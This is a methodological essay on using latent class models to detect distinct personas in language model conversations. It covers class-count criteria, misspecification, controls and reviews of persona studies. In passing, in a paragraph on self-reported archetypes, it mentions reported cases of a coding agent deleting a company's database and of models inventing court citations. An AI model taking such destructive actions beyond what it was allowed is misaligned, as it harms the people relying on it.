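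The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates how well the fitted model would predict new data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the probability of the data under the model, averaged over all the parameter values the model allows. The sample-size-adjusted BIC (aBIC) uses a smaller penalty per parameter than BIC. With 100 rows, each parameter adds a penalty of 2 points in AIC, 4.6 in BIC and 1.4 in aBIC.

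The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) adds to BIC a penalty for uncertain class membership. The penalty is zero if every row certainly belongs to one class, and it grows as the classes overlap more.

For the 100 conversations in the EM example, the criteria agree:

| Classes | Free parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | aBIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −247.6 | 503 | 501 | 514 |
| 2 | 9 | −192.4 | 403 | 398 | 426 |
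| 3 | 14 | −192.4 | 413 | 405 | 449 |

Two classes fit these 16 patterns almost perfectly, so a third adds parameters but barely raises the likelihood. Only 13 of the three-class model's 14 parameters have independent effects on four yes/no items, but counting 13 doesn't change the ranking. Uncertainty about class membership adds 15 points to the two-class BIC, giving an ICL of 442, still far below the 514 for one class.

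Held-out likelihood needs no penalty for extra parameters. The analyst fits the model to some of the rows and averages $\log P(x)$ over the rest. Parameters that only fit chance patterns in the fitted rows lower this average. With a language model, each conversation has to stay whole, and all branches that share a prefix have to fall on the same side of the split.

### Why the chi-squared test fails

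When two ordinary nested models differ by $d$ parameters and the smaller one is true, twice the gain in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom in large samples. This result requires the smaller model to lie in the interior of the larger one's parameter space and each extra parameter to have a definite value there. Mixtures break both conditions. A two-class model reduces to one class when class B's weight is 0, which is the edge of its range, and B's yes probabilities can then take any value without changing the fit. It also reduces to one class when both classes have the same profile, and then the weight can take any value.

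Having the true weight at the edge of its allowed range lowers the statistic. Suppose the analyst knows the profiles of A and B and estimates only the weight of B. If every row comes from A, the best-fitting weight would be negative about half the time if negative weights were allowed. Since they aren't, the statistic is 0 in those cases, and its 5% cut-off is 2.71 instead of the usual 3.84. Estimating B's profile as well raises the statistic, because the algorithm searches all possible profiles for the one that best matches chance patterns in the data. The net effect depends on the battery, so no standard table of critical values covers it.

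The bootstrap likelihood-ratio test builds the reference distribution by simulation.

1. Fit $K-1$ and $K$ classes and record twice the difference in log-likelihood.
2. Simulate several hundred tables with $N$ rows each from the fitted model with $K-1$ classes.
3. Fit both models to every simulated table and record the same statistic.
4. Take the share of simulated values at least as large as the real one as the p-value.

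The analyst raises $K$ until the test no longer rejects the smaller model. In the EM example, the statistic for two classes against one is 110, which tables simulated from the one-class fit would practically never reach. Each simulated fit needs many random starts. If the larger model gets stuck at local maxima in the simulations, the simulated statistics are too small and the test rejects the smaller model too often.

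The bootstrap test can also keep rejecting the smaller model as the analyst adds classes. In *Diverging LMR and BLRT p-values*, a post on the user forum of the statistics package Mplus, Jager (2009) described an analysis of six categorical items from about 1,300 respondents. The bootstrap p-value was .000 at three, four, five and seven classes. The Lo-Mendell-Rubin test, which uses a formula for the reference distribution instead of simulation, gave a p-value of 0.88 at four classes, so an analyst relying on it would have stopped at three. The bootstrap test may still have worked correctly, because its null hypothesis is that the smaller model is exactly true, which is almost never the case for real answers.

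### What the simulations recommend

The standard advice on these criteria comes from *Deciding on the Number of Classes in Latent Class Analysis* (Nylund, Asparouhov and Muthén, 2007), which simulated data with a known number of classes and checked which criteria recovered it. The data came from latent class models, factor mixture models (which put a continuous trait inside each class) and growth mixture models (whose classes are trajectories over time), with 200, 500 or 1,000 rows. BIC did best among the information criteria, and the bootstrap test was a very consistent guide to the number of classes across all three kinds of model.

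*The Intersection of Sample Size, Number of Indicators, and Class Enumeration* (Morovati, 2014), a later dissertation from Nylund's group, ranked the criteria differently. It simulated three or four classes of equal or unequal size, with 7 or 10 items. Some sets of classes were ordered from low to high and others crossed. The adjusted BIC and the bootstrap test performed best across the conditions. The adjusted BIC's lighter penalty plausibly helps when classes are small or overlap. With 200 rows, it adds 2.1 points per parameter, while BIC adds 5.3.

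Both studies simulated data from a mixture, so there was a correct number of classes. Their results are good evidence of how the criteria behave when rows are scarce, but not of how they behave when no number of classes is correct, which is the usual case.

With real data, the criteria often select different numbers of classes. *Digital-Use/Efficiency Phenotypes Versus Professional Role in Explaining Perceived Digital Benefit* (2026), a study of digital tools in anaesthesia and intensive care, fitted one to five classes to 12 yes/no indicators. BIC was best at two classes, while the adjusted BIC kept improving through four. The researchers chose three as a compromise, because the smallest class in the four-class model held only 14 people, and said that this did not identify a single true number. They then repeated the main analysis with two and four classes, as planned. A study of personas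 could do the same, and any conclusion that held at only one value of $K$ would deserve little trust.

### The analyst chooses the number of rows

The number of classes BIC selects depends on the number of rows in the data. Budget usually limits that number in surveys of people, but an analyst studying a language model can choose almost any number.

Suppose an extra class improves the log-likelihood by $g$ per row on average and adds $d$ parameters. Log-likelihoods that use natural logarithms come in units called nats. Over $N$ rows, the first term of BIC falls by $2Ng$ and the penalty rises by $d \ln N$, so BIC prefers the extra class when

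$$2Ng > d \ln N, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{N}{\ln N} > \frac{d}{2g}$$

For classes A and B in the four-question example, fitting two classes instead of one raises the log-likelihood by an average of 0.459 nats per row. This is the average of $\ln(P_2(x)/P_1(x))$ over rows drawn from the two classes, where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the row probabilities under one and two classes. The second class adds five parameters, one weight and four yes probabilities, so BIC favors two classes when $N / \ln N$ exceeds 5.4, which happens from about $N = 15$ rows.

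The same formula applies to misfit unrelated to personas. Suppose a single persona answers the four items, but two of them are near-paraphrases with a leftover correlation of 0.045. For a small correlation $\rho$ between two yes/no items, adding a class that absorbs it raises the log-likelihood by about $\rho^2/2$ nats per row, here 0.001. BIC then favors a second class at about 25,000 rows.

| What produces the gain | Gain per row, in nats | Rows at which BIC adds a second class |
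|---|---|---|
| Classes A and B, with yes rates of 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.459 | 15 |
| The milder pair, with yes rates of 0.75 and 0.55 | 0.0044 | 4,800 |
| One persona, two items with a leftover correlation of 0.045 | 0.001 | 25,000 |

These figures leave out the small gain in fit that any extra parameters bring by chance, which would make the switch come somewhat earlier. AIC switches much sooner, at no more than 5,000 rows in the last case, because its penalty doesn't grow with $N$. BIC's penalty grows very slowly, by a factor of 2.5 between 100 rows and 100,000, while the evidence for an extra class grows by a factor of 1,000.

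Kreutner and colleagues ran about 22,600 survey conversations in under ten hours, so a dataset of 25,000 rows is realistic. At a million rows, the number Song and Hong used, an additional class in a model with five indicators has to raise the log-likelihood by only 0.00004 nats per row to improve BIC.

BIC's reputation for caution comes from studies with about 1,000 rows, the largest sample that Nylund and colleagues simulated. At that size, BIC favors adding a class with five parameters only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 0.017 nats per row. At 100,000 rows, the threshold is only 0.0003 nats per row.

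### Why a slightly wrong model keeps adding classes

Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, studied Bayesian mixtures in which the analyst puts a prior on the number of components and updates it with the data. They proved that if the true distribution isn't a finite mixture of the assumed kind, but such mixtures can approximate it as closely as one likes, the posterior probability of any fixed number of components goes to 0 as the data grow. The proof assumes some regularity conditions on the components, which normal distributions satisfy.

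The proof has two steps. First, with enough data, the posterior concentrates on distributions close to the true one. Second, for any fixed $k$, mixtures with at most $k$ components can't come arbitrarily close to the true distribution, so their posterior probability goes to zero. Likewise, in the BIC calculation, each fixed $k$ leaves some misfit per row, and $N$ times that misfit eventually exceeds any penalty that grows only with $\ln N$.

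In simulations with 50 to 10,000 data points, a normal mixture model settled on the right number of components when the data came from one or two normal components. When the components had the slightly more pointed Laplace shape, the estimated number kept rising as data were added. It also rose when only 1% of the data came from a Laplace distribution and the rest from two normal components. For a set of 3,008 mouse brain cells, the estimated number of cell types matched the accepted number with 100 cells but rose as the sample grew, so the match at 100 was luck.

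The theorem doesn't apply directly to a battery of questions. It requires a distribution that no finite mixture can match, but Montúfar's limit means that $2^{J-1}$ classes can match any distribution over $J$ yes/no items. The number of classes therefore can't grow forever, but it can still rise towards the number that reproduces the table exactly, which may be unrelated to the number of personas. The rise can start quickly, as with the self-copying persona from the tests of local independence, where two classes leave a misfit of about 0.07 nats per row.

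Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran had found the same problem in psychology in 2003. They simulated repeated measurements from one population with a skewed distribution and fitted growth mixture models, which assume a normal distribution within each class. The fit criteria favoured more than one class, although the population had no groups. Two normal curves of different height and position can add up to a skewed one, so a second class can improve the fit criteria without corresponding to a real group.

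A latent class model avoids part of this problem. Within a class, a categorical item can have any set of answer probabilities, so the model can't get the shape of a single item's distribution wrong. Misfit can come only from links between items or from differences among members of a class. The full Bauer and Curran problem returns if the analyst adds the answers into a total score and fits normal curves to the totals. Scores on a scale from 0 to 36 are bounded and often lopsided, and a second class may describe only the lopsidedness.

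*Mixture models for data with unknown distributions* (Newman, 2025) gives a similar example in which each of three true groups has one measurement with two peaks. A normal mixture would need at least four components to fit them. Newman removes this error by letting each measurement take a flexible shape within a class, but he still assumes that measurements are independent within a class.

### Priors on the number of classes

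Some Bayesian methods avoid choosing $K$ by allowing an unlimited number of classes. In a Dirichlet process mixture, each new row joins an existing class with probability proportional to the number of rows already in it, or starts a new class with probability proportional to a constant $\alpha$. This model tends to produce too many classes, although it looks well suited to a language model with an unknown number of personas.

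To see why, suppose that all $N$ rows come from one class, and compare putting them all in one class with putting one row in a class of its own. The prior odds that a particular row is the exception are $\alpha/(N-1)$, but any of the $N$ rows could be the exception, so the odds add up to about $\alpha$. Some rows fit a new class better and others fit it worse, and on average the data leave the odds unchanged. By the same reasoning, an extra class with two rows has odds of $\alpha/2$, one with three rows $\alpha/3$, and so on. The sum of these odds grows without limit as rows accumulate, so the posterior probability of a single class goes to 0 even though there is only one. Cai and colleagues summarise proofs from 2013 and 2014 by Jeffrey Miller and Matthew Harrison that typical Dirichlet process mixtures get the number of components wrong in this way.

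The extra classes can be very small, so an analyst who uses a Dirichlet process can still learn something from the large ones. But the analyst shouldn't report the raw number of classes.

In *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015), Miller and Harrison propose assuming a finite number of classes and putting a prior on that number. With uniform weights, the odds of an extra class that holds only a few rows then shrink in proportion to $1/N$, and the estimate converges to the true number if the rest of the model is correct. They warn that the estimate can be expected to diverge if the component family is wrong, which Cai and colleagues later proved. Capping the number of classes doesn't help much, because the posterior of a misspecified model typically concentrates on the cap.

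Miller and David Dunson proposed the coarsened posterior in 2019 to allow for the model being wrong. It is based on which parameters would generate data close to the observed data, not necessarily identical to them. In practice, this means raising the likelihood to the power $\alpha/(\alpha+N)$, where $\alpha$ is now a number that the analyst sets. The data then never count for more than $\alpha$ rows. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, 25,000 conversations count as about 960, and the leftover correlation of 0.045 no longer justifies an extra class.

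The choice of $\alpha$ determines which differences are too small to matter. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, a five-parameter class has to improve the log-likelihood by roughly 0.017 nats per row, so the selected model would no longer separate the milder pair of personas in the table or pick up the paraphrase effect. The data cannot show that the first difference reflects personas and the second a flaw in the battery.

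### Two fits to human data

In one example, Newman fitted a mixture to 10,000 people's answers to a Big Five personality test, which asked them to rate their agreement with 50 statements about themselves from 1 to 5. His prior made every number of components from 1 to 10,000 equally likely, and the fit gave about 26. He suggests that this may indicate 26 distinguishable personality types. He also notes that five traits with two levels each would make 32 types, but says the two numbers are probably close by coincidence.

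A continuous account seems more plausible. Traits that vary by degrees, together with differences in how people use the scale, would link the answers in ways that one class can't represent, so a mixture has to approximate them with many classes. With this much data, a small improvement in fit is enough to justify another class. Each component has about 101 free parameters, so under BIC it has to gain 0.047 nats per row, which is less than 0.001 nats for each of the 50 answers. Newman's method isn't BIC, so this is only a rough guide to the gain it requires. Still, it would probably have favoured fewer components with 1,000 people and more with 100,000. His method did recover three planted groups from 1,500 simulated rows, but those rows were generated from the model itself.

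The second example used two classes. *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) analysed the answers of 605 students from Singapore and Morocco to 25 mathematics questions, using a model in which ability varies continuously within each class. BIC was 15,677 for one class, 15,637 for two and 15,653 for three, and the third class had a very small weight. If the third class added only a weight, a mean and a spread, twice the log-likelihood would have risen by 3.4, about what three superfluous parameters might add by chance.

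The two classes also match the students' two countries, although the model was fitted without country data. In pairs with one student from each country, the probability of class membership ranked the two correctly 95.5% of the time. The researchers had built the sample from two groups at different levels of ability.

Their second dataset, 3,000 university test results on 26 questions, shows how such comparisons can mislead. BIC was 122,623 for two classes and 123,522 for three, a gap of 899. The three-class model had at most 44 more parameters, which would raise the penalty by only 352, so its log-likelihood must have been at least 270 lower. But a three-class model can always match a two-class one by giving the third class no weight. The search therefore almost certainly missed the best three-class solution, and the comparison provides little evidence about whether a third class exists.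 An analyst should check that the log-likelihood rises with $K$ before using any criterion.

### Criteria that don't depend on the number of rows

When the model is even slightly wrong, more rows always favour more classes, so the analyst should decide in advance how much a class must improve the fit and then collect enough rows to measure that improvement. Held-out likelihood is a suitable scale if the analyst looks at the size of the gain and not only its sign. A class that can add only 0.001 nats per row improves held-out predictions once the training set has more than about 2,500 rows, which is even fewer than BIC needs to add it.

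If the larger model gains $g$ nats per row over the smaller, it takes about $3/g$ new rows, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favour. That is about seven conversations for classes A and B, and 3,000 for the paraphrase effect. An analyst might require a held-out gain of at least 0.01 nats per row, so that 300 new conversations would be enough to show the difference. The cut-off is a judgement, but it does not depend on the number of rows in the study.

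A rule that only requires a minimum gain in log-likelihood per row would discard rare personas. Suppose a model answers ten yes/no items as persona A in 999 of every 1,000 conversations and as persona B in the other one. B is easy to recognize because it says yes to each item 20% of the time, compared with 90% for A, but adding a second class raises the log-likelihood by only 0.006 nats per row. BIC would add the class at about 8,100 conversations, about eight of them from B. If B gives users dangerous advice, it may matter a great deal even at one conversation in a thousand.

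The analyst therefore also needs a minimum class weight, which should depend on the purpose of the study. A study of typical behaviour might ignore classes below 5%, while a safety study might set the limit at 0.1% and collect 100,000 conversations, so that a class at the limit has about 100 rows. A class whose gain is below the minimum should also have a profile far from the others, which the example of B has and the paraphrase class lacks.

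ICL nearly provides such a check, because its penalty for uncertain membership grows in proportion to $N$. In large samples, it adds a class only if the gain per row exceeds the added uncertainty per row. For the milder pair of personas, the gain is 0.0044 nats per row and the added uncertainty is 0.54 nats, so ICL would select one class at any sample size. This avoids many spurious classes, but it also misses real personas that differ only slightly.

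Finally, the analyst can check how the number of classes changes with sample size. Cai and colleagues refitted their model to nested subsets of the data, and an analyst with 50,000 conversations can do the same with 500, 5,000 and all of them. If the model finds two classes at every size, as it would for A and B with truly independent answers, the number of classes does not depend on the number of conversations. If the number of classes keeps rising, the analyst can read the conversations in each new class. A new class of a few conversations unlike all the rest may be a rare persona that a smaller sample missed, whereas one that splits an existing class into two similar halves is more likely to be a correction for misfit.

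## Deciding whether a class is a persona

An analyst who reports a persona claims that a class improves the fit, that it recurs in new data, and that it reflects a stable way of answering that also governs other behaviour. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next. For example, two items that are near-paraphrases can produce a spurious class in a large sample. That class would recur in any new sample of that size, because both items would still be in the battery, but it would not predict what the model does elsewhere.

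### Replication on new questions

Repeating the same questions in new conversations rules out little besides chance, so the analyst has to change the questions to rule out quirks of wording.

The simplest check with a reworded battery is to keep the fitted weights and profiles fixed and see how well they predict the new answers. If classes A and B from the four-question example are real, and the language model responds to the new wording in the same way, two classes should again predict the answers better than one, by about 0.459 nats per row. A class that came from two near-paraphrases stops improving the predictions once the rewording makes the two items different.

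Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that wording can matter a great deal. They gave eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families a personality questionnaire and a values questionnaire. In the personality questionnaire, an item's trait explained 49% of the variation in a model's scores across items, against 9% expected by chance. They then rewrote the items to make the traits less obvious, for instance by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when others have nothing left to say. The share fell to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. For the values questionnaire, it fell from 53% to 43%, with a drop in only five models.

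Song and colleagues conclude that the models partly recognise what a question measures and answer to match. Some of the drop may also come from rewritten items that measure the traits less well. The result concerns each model's average answers, so it doesn't show that a class of runs would disappear under rewording. But a class of "anxious" runs might consist of runs that recognised the anxiety items and took one side on all of them. Making the items' wording less obvious is a good way to test this.

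Entirely new items have no fitted profiles, so the analyst compares class memberships instead. The language model answers both the original and new batteries in each conversation, and the analyst fits each battery separately to sort the conversations into classes. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well the two groupings agree. It counts the pairs of conversations that both groupings put in the same class or both put in different classes, and corrects for chance, so it is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

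Even when classes are real personas, the ARI between groupings from two short batteries won't reach 1, because each battery misassigns some conversations. If conversations from classes A and B answered two batteries of four items each, the two groupings would agree on 91% of conversations, compared with 56% for unrelated groupings, and the ARI would be 0.68. An analyst can work out this ceiling by simulation before deciding that an observed value is too low.

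### Predicting answers within a conversation

If a persona holds throughout a conversation, some of its answers should predict the others. To test this, the analyst fits the classes on one set of conversations, then hides an answer in each new conversation and predicts it from the rest. With classes A and B and a fifth item like the other four, knowing the first four answers lowers the average prediction loss on the fifth from 0.619 to 0.412 nats.

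Other mechanisms also make answers predictable, but they give different probabilities of a yes on the fifth item:

| First four answers | Classes A and B | A graded tendency | One persona that repeats itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes, yes | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| No, no, no, no | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.36 |

The graded tendency is the beta distribution used earlier, and the repeating persona copies its previous answer with probability 0.48. The copying can be detected by comparing rows that end in the same answer but differ before it. After a final no, the copying persona has the same chance of a yes whatever came earlier, whereas with classes A and B the chance is 0.87 or 0.20.

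Classes are much harder to tell apart from a graded tendency with this test, since both persist through the conversation. A model that keeps its answers consistent with all its earlier ones could also pass it. To rule out that explanation, the analyst can branch the conversation after a shared opening, assign the class from the answers in one branch and predict the answers in another. A failed prediction doesn't rule out a persona, because the opening may not have settled one.

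### Predicting text and actions

The definition of a persona covers more than answers to a battery, so the hardest test is whether the class predicts what the model writes or does when it isn't being asked about itself. Song and colleagues ran a version of this test, treating each whole model as one row of data. They used 104 real queries people had put to chatbots or advice forums, each with five candidate responses. Earlier work had used ratings from 681 people to link these responses to values and personality traits. For each model, they computed the probability of generating each response and used these probabilities to rank the values and traits its text favoured.

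Two questionnaires on the same values ranked them similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, and the average for personality was 0.77. The correlations between a questionnaire and the generated text were only 0.31 and 0.28 for values, and 0.26 and 0.11 for personality. People's questionnaire profiles did predict which responses they found close to their own thinking, so the two kinds of measure aren't unrelated. The test used responses written in advance, and a model's own free text might behave differently. Still, this is good evidence that questionnaire answers are a poor guide to a model's advice, so a class based on them needs a separate check.

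For runs of a single model, one copy of the conversation answers the battery and another handles an ordinary request, such as advice on whether to invest some savings. Raters who don't know the class then score the advice. Suppose persona A recommends a risky investment 10% of the time and persona B 40%. With only four items, some conversations are assigned to the wrong class, so the observed rates would be about 10% and 37%. With 100 conversations, that difference is nearly three standard errors, so the test doesn't need many conversations when personas differ this much. The analyst should choose the outcome in advance, since one of twenty outcomes will probably differ by chance.

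### A positive control

Before trusting a null result or a discovery, the analyst should check that the whole procedure finds personas when they are present. In a positive control, the analyst writes two or more persona descriptions, assigns each to a known share of the conversations, hides the labels and runs the analysis. The fit has to recover the number of personas, their weights and the persona assigned to each conversation.

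The nearest published experiment comes from Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*. They gave five persona profiles to DeepSeek-chat (version 3) and had each profile complete a 120-item personality questionnaire 300 times at a temperature of 0.7. Each profile had a full version and a thin one, reduced to little more than age, gender and occupation. They then clustered the resulting trait scores, both for five pairs of profiles and for all five together, and compared the clusters with the true profiles:

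| Profiles clustered | ARI, thin versions | ARI, full versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| All five | 0.73 | 0.98 |

Most pairs were easy to separate even from thin descriptions, except profiles 4 and 5, whose average scores were the closest together. If errors fall equally on both profiles, an ARI of 0.08 means that about 36% of the questionnaires were put in the wrong group, and 0.92 means about 2%. Guessing would give 50%. This pair accounts for nearly all of the shortfall when Bai and colleagues clustered the five thin profiles together, since a method that sorted three profiles perfectly and split the other two at random would have an ARI of 0.75.

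The fuller descriptions helped mainly by making each profile's scores less scattered. The distance between the centres of profiles 4 and 5 rose only from 2.0 to 2.6. So whether a fit recovers two personas depends on how scattered each one's scores are as well as on how far apart their centres are.

This is easier than finding personas in unprompted runs, because the groups were the same size and Bai and colleagues knew how many there were. Prompted personas are also unusually far apart. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models personas with high or low levels of each personality trait. In every model that followed these instructions closely, the high and low groups differed by more than six standard deviations on average. Human groups usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations. If two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores, about one respondent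 in 700 falls on the wrong side of the midpoint when the gap is six standard deviations, compared with 40% when it is 0.5.

A fit that recovers a pirate persona and a librarian persona is weak evidence that the same procedure would find two mild variants of an assistant. The analyst can make this control informative by making the persona descriptions more similar, and moving one persona's mixture weight closer to zero, until the fit fails. The last successful fit shows the smallest difference and the rarest persona that the procedure can detect.

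A positive control that assigns personas by prompt can also hide the fatal mistake of asking each item in a separate call. Prompted personas still show up in such data, but personas the model takes on by itself vanish. A better control gives every conversation the same prompt, which tells the model to pick one of two roles, write down its choice and then answer all the items. The written choices are the true memberships, and the fit can recover them only if each set of answers comes from a single conversation.

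### A negative control

The procedure should also find no persona when there isn't one. A quick way to check this is to shuffle each column of the real table separately across the rows. This keeps each column's yes rate but breaks the links between answers, so the shuffled table has one class by construction. If the procedure still finds two classes, it is fitting chance patterns.

Shuffling also removes the effects of carry-over, layout and near-paraphrases, so it can't show whether these produce false personas. To test that, the analyst runs a control with the same persona description in every conversation and collects the answers exactly as in the real study. The description needs to be detailed because a model could play several of the people that a thin description fits, and an analyst who found two classes wouldn't know whether the control had failed. Bai and colleagues report that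 runs of a single thin profile gave broader spreads with several peaks, while the full profiles gave single peaks. However, they measured distance from the profile's average, and several peaks in that distance needn't mean several groups.

An analyst can test whether a procedure mistakes response style for a persona by adding a response style to existing data. Suppose all the answers come from one persona that says yes half the time. In a random half of the conversations, the analyst changes each no to a yes with probability 0.6, and in the other half each yes to a no with the same probability. The yes rates become 0.8 and 0.2, the correlation between items becomes 0.36, and a latent class model will correctly report two classes. The procedure passes only if a later step rules out that these classes are personas. Reverse-keyed items should help, because the changes ignore what each item asks.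 Free text should also help, because the analyst altered only the table of yes/no answers.

A single negative control that produces no persona is only weak evidence that false alarms are rare. If none of 60 control tables produces a persona, the false-alarm rate is probably below 5%.

### Types that researchers have named

Several studies name the ways of answering that they find in language models. Two from 2026 use the word "archetype", and in both the types come from data about humans.

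Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, asked 22 models to rate themselves on 464 scales between opposites such as orderly and chaotic, using a separate call for each rating. Earlier research had reduced human ratings of 2,000 fictional characters on the same scales to six axes, with names such as fool–hero and angel–demon. Prama and colleagues placed each model on these fixed axes and listed its closest characters. GPT-5.0 was on the hero and angel sides, close to the android Data from *Star Trek*, while Qwen2.5-32B leaned towards fool and demon and was close to Macbeth.

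Prama and colleagues fitted no classes, and each model supplies only one row. They did test whether each model's ratings were consistent with one another, by predicting its rating on each scale from its other 463 ratings, using the way traits go together in the fictional characters. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.76 to 0.87 for the twelve models they count as closed and −0.03 to 0.49 for the ten open ones. A high correlation shows that a model's ratings combine traits much as the characters do, but a model that always chose the admirable end of a scale would probably score well too. The gap between closed and open models may also be partly an artefact. One passage of the paper gives a temperature of 1.0 for all ratings, and another gives 0 for the closed models. If only the open models ran at the higher temperature, their ratings would be noisier.

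A persona name can also describe very little of the variation in a model's ratings. The axes behind Llama 4's "Outcast-Fool-Brute" label explain about 3% of the variance in its ratings, compared with 64% for the three axes behind GPT-5.0's label. Prama and colleagues also compare the ratings with reported failures, such as invented court citations and a coding agent that deleted a company's database. These cases show that a model can rate itself as careful and still do harm, but the study doesn't test whether models with different ratings fail at different rates.

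Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, derived their types from the World Values Survey answers of about 95,000 people, collected between 2017 and 2022. They converted each person's answers into scores on ten basic values and clustered a sample of 20,000 people. They chose the number of clusters, five, by inspecting the results and measuring how well separated the clusters were. Each cluster's name, such as "Curious Idealist" (37% of people) or "Dynamic Challenger" (10.5%), describes its highest-scoring values. They then gave 106 models 242 survey items in 625 contexts, averaged each model's answers into one profile, and matched each profile to the nearest human type.

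A model can be nearest to a type without belonging to it. Nine of the twelve models that Zhang and colleagues list as closed were nearest to the "Dynamic Challenger" type. Gemini 2.5 Pro was matched to "Conventional Authority", a type marked by a high score on power, but Gemini's highest scores were on universalism, hedonism and benevolence. Gemini's profile lies 1.505 from the human average and the type lies 0.316 from it, so the two are at least 1.19 apart. That is more than twice the average distance between humans, which Zhang and colleagues give as 0.527. They also conclude that most advanced models lie outside the human range.

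The human types also call for caution. Zhang and colleagues describe the human population as one densely connected cloud, and a clustering algorithm will divide such a cloud into five clusters even if it contains no distinct groups. Their text and table also differ on which values are highest for two of the types. The Curious Idealist, for example, is high on stimulation and self-direction in the text but on power, universalism and conformity in the table. These problems have no bearing on whether the models' average profiles are accurate, but they make the types a poor basis for calling any model an idealist or a challenger.

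### When many personas give few classes

Even when the analyst knows which personas are in the data, the classes may not correspond to them. Xiao and colleagues gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. Answering as these personas, the models completed a 44-item personality questionnaire, judged 131 moral scenarios and introduced themselves in free text. Personas that should have differed gave much the same answers, which Xiao and colleagues call "persona collapse".

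On the personality questionnaire, seven of the eight models produced answers that were more clustered than those of 2,058 human respondents. One of the seven, CoSER-Llama-8B, chose the middle option 83.7% of the time and never used the second or fourth. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 did little to fill the gaps between clusters. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-32B played the 2,058 human respondents. On a two-dimensional map, the people's answers spread out evenly, while the model's formed separate clusters. Such maps can exaggerate gaps, but the clustering statistic for the 1,144 personas also indicates clustering.

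A latent class model fitted to such a table would find far fewer classes than there were personas, each grouping descriptions that the language model treats alike. It would be wrong to name a class after one of its members, or to conclude that the language model can play only as many roles as there are classes. CoSER-Llama-8B was the most collapsed model on personality, yet it used a wider range of answers on the moral scenarios than any other model. Qwen3-4B covered the human range of personality answers best, but all its personas gave the same answer on 17 of the 131 scenarios. A replication should therefore include new items of a different kind.

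Matching human clusters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a class to be a persona. A language model could have a stable persona that no group of people shares, such as an assistant that denies having feelings. A model with one persona could also reproduce human clusters if its prompts contained the demographic differences behind them. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, the match between persona clusters and human ones depended heavily on the topic, and the results from Xiao and colleagues give a reason to expect poor matches.

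Extra variation is an equally weak sign that a class is a persona. Xiao and colleagues had each persona introduce itself three times and measured how much of the variation in language was between personas and how much was between repetitions by the same persona. The share between personas was 33% in Llama-3.1-8B and 28% in a version with extra training on literary characters. It was 34% in Qwen3-32B, 23% in a version that Xiao and colleagues trained for role-play, and 22% in one that also had reinforcement learning. So after training meant to improve role-play, a larger share of the variation came from repetitions by the same persona.

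An analyst who saw only the repetitions might suspect that a second persona had appeared. Xiao and colleagues treat the variation among repetitions as noise, and its share of the total variation can also rise because the roles have become more alike. Three introductions per persona aren't enough to decide between these explanations without a battery of questions, which records which answers occur together.

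### From prompted personas to unprompted runs

The best argument for reading classes as personas is that language models can take on different personas and change their preferences accordingly, which a model with a single fixed set of preferences couldn't do. Zhang and colleagues raised the power score of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.44 to 0.85 with a targeted prompt. Song and colleagues gave seven models demographic descriptions, such as a woman, a person over 80 or a right-wing voter, and compared the resulting shifts in values with differences between the same groups in the European Social Survey. They measured the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of shifts point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. On the longer values questionnaire, the similarity averaged 0.60 and reached 0.95 for people aged 20 to 39.

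The effect did not extend to the text the models were likely to generate, where the average similarity was −0.03. The descriptions still changed the text, with similarities of 0.62 for women and −0.59 for men, and 0.65 for left-wing people and −0.69 for right-wing people. Human differences for opposite groups point in roughly opposite directions, so both descriptions in each pair probably moved the text in much the same direction. Even for prompted personas, then, the questionnaire evidence is much stronger than the evidence from behaviour.

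Persona prompts don't measure the mixing weights, which determine how often each persona appears in unprompted runs. A prompt can reveal the item profile of persona B, but it also makes B far more likely to appear. Suppose B has a weight of one in a million without a prompt, and the prompt multiplies its odds by a million. B then appears in half the prompted conversations, but a sample of 100,000 unprompted conversations has only about a 10% chance of including B at all. A model can therefore respond strongly to persona prompts even if all the unprompted runs come from one persona.

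Prompted profiles are still useful for testing a name given to a class. The analyst records how the model answers under several candidate descriptions and fits classes to the unprompted runs. If an unprompted class resembles one of the prompted profiles, the analyst can use that profile's description to predict how conversations in the class will answer items not used in the match, and what they will write. With many descriptions and a short battery, some profile will resemble any class by chance, so the match is weak evidence until those predictions succeed.

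The conversations without a role in *Stable Personas* would suit this test because DeepSeek V3.2 may have answered as a machine in some of them and as an ordinary adult in others. The analyst could get the two class profiles by prompting the model for each kind of answer, then estimate only the mixing weight from the 50 conversations. If the conversations that the symptom scale assigns to the machine class also contain accounts of a machine's workday, the class predicts something beyond answers to the scale. However, the model's account may have been in its context when it filled in the scale, so the analyst would need to repeat the test with the account and the scale in separate copies of the conversation.
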